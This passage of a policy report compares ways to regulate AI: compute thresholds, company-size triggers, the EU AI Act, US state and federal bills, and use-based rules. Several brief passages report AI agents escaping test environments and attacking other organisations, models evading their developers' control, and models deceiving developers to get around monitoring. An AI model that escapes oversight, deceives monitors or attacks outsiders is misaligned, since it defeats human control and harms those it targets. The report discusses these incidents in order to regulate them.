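The gap between the two columns grows 12-fold a year, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. Heim and Koessler add that regulators would also have reason to raise the threshold if covered models proved to pose little risk, or if cheaper training brought many poorly funded developers under the rules.

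The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that likes SB 53's narrowness, also worries that the fixed compute threshold will go out of date. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, half the pace that Ho and colleagues found for language models. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 53 months.

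If the American states lowered their threshold to 10^25, they would cover Llama 3.1 405B and probably many of the Claude models that McCandlish described, although he said some were "well below" 10^26 without saying how far. They would still miss DeepSeek V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section's example. Covering those two would require a threshold of about 10^24, which would also cover a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10^24). People can run a model of that size on a good home computer.

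Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. At full speed, 1,000 A100s reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over five weeks. Many more customers place orders of that size, and a cloud company has far less reason to notice one than an order for 10,000 chips for a year.

### Counting fine-tuning and distillation

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They add that downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. They also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In 2024 legislators could reasonably leave those improvements out because they used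 so little compute. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, and a pretraining-only count would probably put GPT-4o and o1 close together despite the wide gap in their scores.

The EU and the three states do count later training by the same developer. It is less clear how later training by a different company should be treated.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, would have extended its duties to any company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million doing so. From 2027, a state agency could have set the compute minimum, but the $10 million minimum would have stayed. The compute minimum was much harder to reach than the spending minimum. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and at that price 3 × 10^25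 FLOP would cost around $50 million. The fine-tuning rule also applied only if the original model was already covered, so a company could have spent heavily on reinforcement learning for an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without triggering it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

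This adjusts to the size of the original model, but the limit becomes oddly high for the largest ones. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model and stay under the Commission's guideline. Using the same amount to train a new model would create a presumption of systemic risk.

California's statute leaves it unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute used to train the original. Lawfare warns that if it need not, application developers such as Cursor could fine-tune open-weight models and deploy near-frontier systems with little oversight, but if it must, any business that lightly adjusts a large open-weight model might qualify as a frontier developer. Lawfare proposes counting the combined compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development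 business, which would include Google and Microsoft but exclude Airbnb. The Legislature would have to enact this change.

Distillation raises a harder version of the same problem, because the student is a separate model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. At DeepSeek's prices, that buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the compute that the main definition requires. But the teacher had to be a frontier model, so the clause would not have covered students of teachers below 10^26 FLOP, a group that may include most of the Claude models released in 2026. The 2026 amendments brought the definition into line with California's and appear to have removed the clause.

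A recital of the EU AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, takes a weaker approach and counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens for a student model. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Adding this to the student's total will seldom take it over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The teacher's training compute would be enough by itself to put the student over, but counting it would also treat a small, weak student as if it were the teacher.

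### Lower thresholds for one field

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The threshold reflected the idea that such a model may pose a biological danger at a size where a general language model does not.

Evo 2 would have crossed that threshold, but smaller biological models would not. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. A biological model can therefore be far below 10^23 and still be among the most useful in its field, though this does not make AlphaFold 2 dangerous. The word "primarily" also left a gap. If a developer mixed Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters of DNA with 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, DNA would make up 48% of the data and the general threshold would arguably apply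 instead. The extra text would double the cost of training, which makes this workaround less attractive.

Such a threshold also needs a field with its own kind of data, as biology has. Cyberattacks have no such data, because models learn to find security flaws from largely the same code as they learn to write and repair software. A low threshold for models trained on code would therefore cover coding assistants generally. Even in biology, a low threshold wouldn't cover a chatbot that explains laboratory methods in plain English.

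### Testing capability instead of counting compute

Measuring a model's capabilities would avoid these problems if legislators could find a way to do it early and affordably. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests track risk better than compute, but they object to using them as the first filter because a developer can run them only on a model it has already trained. A developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly if its own results decide whether the law applies. A weak result may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model.

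Some drafts of SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold and also any model of similar capability. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" and defends it as better than nothing. A small developer would have to test its model to learn whether it matched one trained with 10^26 FLOP, so the clause partly brings back the universal testing that the threshold was supposed to avoid. Ordinary benchmarks cost much less than an expert study of whether a model helps with weapons, so a law could reduce the burden by requiring the expensive tests only above a certain benchmark score. Developers would then have a reason to keep their scores just under the cutoff.

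Another option is "effective compute", which multiplies the number of training operations by the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to some base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's would count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy but much harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a method can depend on the size of the run, so no single multiplier is right for all models. A regulator would also need details of training methods that companies guard closely.

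For now, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones.

### Designation by the European Commission

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. It also lets the Commission designate a model trained with any amount of compute if the Commission decides that the model has such capabilities or an equivalent impact.

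1. The Commission acts on its own initiative, or the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it sends a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model.
2. The Commission collects evidence. It can demand documents from the provider.
3. It assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the number of parameters; the size or quality of the training data; the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost and energy use; the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example; benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use; its reach among businesses; and its number of registered end users.
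4. If it designates the model, the provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

Annex XIII presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test suits models that customers use through an account with the developer. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine doesn't register with anyone, so the count may understate a popular open-weight model's reach.

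The wording of Article 51 creates a more serious limit. The law judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Designation therefore suits a model that reaches the frontier with unusually little compute, but it works much less well for a low-compute model that reaches last year's level, even if that level was enough to help with a serious attack. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its impact, but a provider with few users would have a good argument against this.

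Designation also takes time and staff. The Commission has to learn that the model exists, gather evidence and defend its decision against a company that may go to court. If the developer has already released the parameters, people will have made copies before the duties apply. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so other developers can see how it uses the power.

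The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks to it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. Either change would cover a whole group of models without a separate case against each one.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of the company's size, and Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which would escape a large developer's duties under SB 53 until its revenue grew.

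Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused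 damage or deaths on that scale.

A developer must meet both tests, so lowering the compute threshold changes nothing for smaller companies. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, neither Anthropic's framework nor SB 53 would cover it. If the start-up used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have reporting duties under SB 53 but none under Anthropic's framework. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, that might stop a state from later extending those duties to smaller developers. Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

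### California's 2026 review

California began to reconsider SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on outside evaluators, emergency shutdown and incident reporting. On 18 November the agencies published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report prepared with advice from four outside experts.

The immediate reason was a series of incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked other organisations. McCandlish has blamed the 10^26 figure for leaving the break-in at Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation, but press coverage points to the law's reporting rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Pho's *California’s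 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. If OpenAI's models were also below 10^26, the law would have missed the attack for two reasons, and lowering the compute figure would have removed only one.

The report recommends widening the definition of an incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose cases in which they lose control of a model. CalMatters adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. It also lists recommendations for state licences for auditors, state safety and security standards, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, but mentions no change to the 10^26 threshold.

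Descriptions of the plan differ on which companies it would bind. The Governor of California promises baseline standards for "all AI companies" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the standards would apply to every large frontier AI company. If the Legislature keeps the present meaning of "frontier", companies that stay below 10^26 FLOP would still have no duties. If it takes the Governor's phrase literally, the standards would cover a two-person firm that fine-tunes a small model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make in putting SB 53 into practice.

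None of the recommendations is law yet. Wiblin notes that a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately or the governor called a special session. On the 3-fold estimate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 began will need about 1.1 × 10^25 by January 2028. If legislators set the new threshold at 10^25, the compute needed for that capability would fall below it within about two months of the law's start.

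The report also proposes that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The proposal is meant to slow the automation of AI development, but the figures would cover all of a company's computing, including experiments that never count toward any model's training total.

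## Regulating large developers whatever model they train

The quarterly reports that California is considering would cover all of a company's computing, whichever model it was used for. Entity-based regulation extends that idea to safety duties in general. The law applies to developers with certain features, such as a large research budget, and their duties cover all their models and how they run the company. A large laboratory could no longer escape the rules by training an equally capable model with fewer operations.

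*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes a detailed case for this approach. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House science office. Ball now works at OpenAI, which such rules would cover. The paper concerns only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the five to ten American companies that build them.

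### Risks that come from the whole company

Some risks they describe have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or secretly drop an internal check against such failures.

Other risks depend on how models work together. Suppose a developer has a highly capable AI agent that lacks dangerous, unpublished data about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing the agent alone would not reveal what the two could do together, and the weaker model might fall below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to systems in which hundreds of small models divide up a task. If every model in the system is below the threshold, a law that applies to each model separately places no duties on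 the developer.

A company can also do damage with a model it never releases, for example by using it to trade on financial markets. If it uses a faulty model to train or monitor later ones, the fault can spread to them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. American law regulates drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. They argue that a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and its developer has to keep monitoring it. The comparison works less well for open-weight models, since a developer can't monitor or repair copies on other people's computers.

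Company-wide duties also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model must specify which changes require a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it finds in systems it is training, storing or using. Between reports, the company would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk.

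### Choosing a trigger

The sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because it counts planned spending, it would cover a well-funded new laboratory before the laboratory finished training anything. Legislators could use revenue or total computing power instead, but each measures something different.

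Revenue is the easiest measure to check because companies already keep accounts of it. But a laboratory funded by investors can build an advanced model with almost no revenue. A supermarket chain can have billions in revenue without building such a model, so a revenue test has to come with some test of what the company does.

Research spending is a more relevant measure because it includes the experiments, failed runs and teacher models that a single model's training compute total can leave out. But accountants would have to separate general-purpose AI research from other work, such as improving a search engine, and companies would have some room to classify their spending so that they stayed below the threshold.

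Total compute means all the operations a company performs on chips it owns or rents. The company in the earlier example, whose two products share a training run, is above 10^26 FLOP by this measure even though neither product is. Cloud companies could help check the figure. But a developer with a popular chatbot also uses a lot of compute to answer customers, so legislators would have to decide whether to count that. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest counting money spent on compute, which raises the same question.

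They expect any of these triggers to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

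A laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on AI research but has never used more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would have no duties under the three state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover it and all its models. They give OpenAI's o1-mini as a real example. This small reasoning model from 2024 outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

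The same trigger misses a capable model from a small laboratory. At the price DeepSeek gave for training V3, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million, less than 2% of the $1 billion trigger. That price leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but a laboratory with a budget of $100 million could pay for those and still be far below the trigger. An American law can formally cover a foreign laboratory that offers its model in the United States, but checking the laboratory's research budget would be much harder, especially if it is a private company whose government won't cooperate.

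### Requiring both tests or either

A law can join a company test and a compute test with "and" or with "or", and the choice makes a large difference. The table applies California's figures to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue a year | Over 10^26 FLOP? | Over $500 million? | Covered if law requires both | Covered if law accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
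| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small laboratory | 5 × 10^24 | $5 million | No | No | No | No |

Each test alone covers two companies. If the law applies only to companies that meet both tests, it covers just the established laboratory, because a company that fails either one is exempt. If meeting either test is enough, the law covers three companies. Adding a second required test can never bring more companies under the law, however low legislators set the threshold.

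SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, as Utah's HB 286 would have done had it not failed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the Utah bill's heaviest duties as applying to developers above 10^26 operations that earned at least $500 million a year. Requiring both tests exempts small companies, but also any efficient laboratory that trains below the compute threshold and earns enough to comply easily. Applying the duties to developers that meet either test would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover some large businesses with no advanced AI unless the law limited the revenue test to AI developers.

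Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP makes a developer responsible for its risky activities in general. The July 2025 version of SB 53 came close to this. Such a rule would cover Anthropic's smaller Claude models if the company had trained one model above the threshold. It would still not cover a company that kept every model below the threshold.

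### The FRONTIER Act

The most prominent federal bill on advanced AI combines criteria about the company with the compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that their longer June draft placed its binding duties on companies that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained the most powerful models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, has three tiers, and a developer must cross 10^26 FLOP to enter any of them. The table takes its definitions from the bill and its account of the duties from Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

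| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance |
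| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed organisation judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

The financial tests include affiliates, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid regulation by splitting into several companies. The spending test for a large developer works out to about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. The test counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, so a developer just below the threshold could cross it by doing more safety work.

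Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could spend $15 billion over three years and have no duties if all its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, although a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes coverage as tied to "substantial AI research and development investments". Even a very large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but this power doesn't appear to extend to smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

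For frontier models, the bill regulates some of the conduct that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. A large developer's framework must address the decision to use a model internally, the security of unpublished parameters, and internal governance. Reportable incidents include losing control of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and take account of more efficient algorithms, but if those algorithms justified a lower compute threshold, only Congress could set it.

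The bill's definitions do not exempt open-weight models. Letting others copy or modify a frontier model counts as deploying it. The bill lists releasing a model's parameters as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The required security measures protect only parameters that are not public. The bill does not cover open-weight models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, such as DeepSeek V3.

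The July text would also limit how states could regulate such models. Section 9(b), as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), would bar them from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The phrase "artificial intelligence developers" is broader than "frontier developers". If courts read it literally, a state could not require incident reports from the developer of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model, and the federal bill wouldn't require them either. States could still enforce general law, protect minors and regulate those who deploy or use AI.

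On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a section-by-section summary that turns this ban into a minimum standard, which she calls "floor preemption". The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. A state threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably survive if covering more developers counts as greater protection, but someone would have to decide whether it does. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased.

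The bill's sponsors will need to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, which may help the version that preserves stronger state laws. Industry groups still want a single national standard. At a December debate, which Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to the June draft's three-year bar on state action, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

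### Whether size is a sign of danger

A company's size indicates how much it can spend, but even a small company may be able to afford to train a dangerous model, especially a specialised biological one. As training becomes more efficient, a rule triggered by a developer's spending will miss more developers, much as a fixed compute threshold does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators most need to learn about new risks, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or act with unprecedented independence. They expect these to appear first at the companies building the most advanced systems. Government also has few people who understand the technology, and a high spending trigger focuses them on those companies while sparing start-ups. This is a good reason to regulate large developers as companies, but smaller developers may still pose risks.

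Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, on which Ball was an adviser, also treats gathering evidence as the main purpose of SB 53. Its summary says that California's early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages risk for years. If evidence is the purpose, leaving out a leading laboratory because its models are efficient would seriously limit what the state learns about some of the most capable systems. The state would lose less information by leaving out a small company well behind the frontier, but that company's model may still help someone carry out an attack.

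Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for regulating systems behind the frontier. Separate rules for smaller companies whose models could help with biological weapons might work if there were only a manageable number of them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They most firmly support investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of the most advanced AI models.

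## Regulating what AI systems are used for

Use-based regulation puts duties on organisations that build or run AI systems for particular purposes, such as hiring, lending, diagnosis or companionship. The duties do not depend on the model, so more efficient training does not take a system outside the law. A lender that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage does the same harm whether its software runs on a small model or a large one, and the lender usually did not train the model.

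Such rules also leave most AI products alone. The European Commission took this approach in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). The draft would have imposed strict duties on software that screened job applicants but not on spam filters. It did not address general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of purposes. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out this gap that August, and legislators later added the separate duties for models. The rules on uses remain the larger part of the Act.

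### How the EU classifies a use

A system's classification depends mainly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose can make a system high-risk in two ways.

Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, and people's safety depends on them. This applies only if EU product law already requires an independent assessment of the product. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists specific uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. In employment, for example, it includes ranking job applicants but not keeping the interview calendar. The Dutch tax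 agency's program for finding benefit fraud would probably count as high-risk.

A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it only does a narrow clerical task or improves work a person has finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies, which rules out most tools that score applicants or borrowers. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept the requirement.

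### What providers and deployers must do

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. As the provider, it must do the following:

1. Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them.
2. Check the training and test data for gaps, errors and bias.
3. Write technical documentation, and build the tool so that it keeps logs.
4. Design it so that a person can understand its output and override it, and test its accuracy and security.
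5. Assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and register it.
6. Monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents.

For most Annex III uses, the provider does the fifth step itself, without an outside inspector.

The employer that buys the tool is the deployer, so it must follow the provider's instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the system. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, but public bodies, lenders that score credit, and companies that price life or health insurance do.

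Few of these duties apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First group of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on intimate imagery without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

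Legislators cited late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as their reasons. They also clarified a grace period for existing products. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling copies of the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then change little. Many tools run on a model that another company updates every few months, which may lead to disputes over whether a new model counts as a significant change.

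### Taking on the provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that sets up a general office assistant to rank applicants has changed the assistant's purpose in this way. The agency must then take all six steps above, even if it never changed the model's parameters.

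The Omnibus spells out what the assistant's original provider must give the agency: documentation good enough to assess compliance, a list of known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. But the provider doesn't have to give any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use. The agency would then have all the duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them. It could choose another provider, which may be what legislators wanted, but every provider has the same reason to add that sentence.

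### Banned practices

Since February 2025, the Act has banned social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. The largest companies can be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

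The two bans that apply from 2 December 2026 cover systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A user breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. A provider breaks them by offering a system intended for that purpose. A provider also breaks them by offering a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can be made to produce such images reliably without significant technical modification. In the recitals, the European Union lists cleaned training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

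This second test covers the product's abilities and protections as well as its declared purpose. It applies even to an image generator small enough to run on a home computer, so a use rule can impose something like a safety duty far below any compute threshold. The bans are harder to apply to open releases because they cover AI systems, and a developer that publishes only parameters, without an interface, could argue that it has released a model rather than a system. Retraining the model to remove its safeguards is arguably also a significant technical modification, for which the original developer would not be responsible.

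### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk uses of AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes how the law's start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 amid a federal legal challenge and criticism from industry. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

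Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the replacement focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. It also covers employers, and Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises them to check the tools they use for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management.

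California regulated a narrower use, the discipline and dismissal of workers. Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may never rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't, the employer may not use the result. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system.

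The statute covers almost any software that turns data into a score or recommendation and materially affects people. That could include an attendance tracker, which no compute threshold would capture. The law does not apply to hiring, so it bars California employers from relying on software alone to dismiss an employee but not to reject an applicant. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even harmless tools.

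### China's rules on AI companions

China's rules on human-like companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", as Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports, and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and research. Providers must remind users after two hours of continuous use, interrupt when they detect signs of dependency, and intervene when a user is in extreme distress. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer companion services to children under 14.

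Companies changed their products before the rules took effect. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Tencent withdrew custom personas from its chatbot Yuanbao in June. Alibaba set a date in July to do the same for Qwen, as did ByteDance for Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users. NetEase announced that it would close a companion app.

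However, withdrawing a feature doesn't necessarily end the use. Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to The Star's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). The companies also removed more than the rules required. The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* notes that people had used the same features to make tutors and personal assistants, which the rules exempt.

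Penalties from other Chinese campaigns are weak evidence of how strictly regulators will enforce the companion rules. China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) describes warnings and correction orders against three platforms, but these came in April under the rules on labelling AI content. The removal of more than 3,500 AI products in the first half of the year was also part of a separate campaign.

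In a Chinese legal study, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the companion rules for loose definitions and for not separating the duties of direct and indirect providers. A start-up that builds a companion on another company's small model would be a direct provider, and the model's developer would be an indirect one. They also want the rules to include mental state among the criteria for identifying vulnerable users, and to require a risk assessment before launch.

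### Whether employers comply

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced better evidence on compliance than any of these newer laws. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary, and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Eighteen employers had posted an audit (4.6%) and 13 had posted a notice (3.3%). These are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. An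 employer that decides its tool meets none of these conditions doesn't have to tell anyone, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that is breaking the law.

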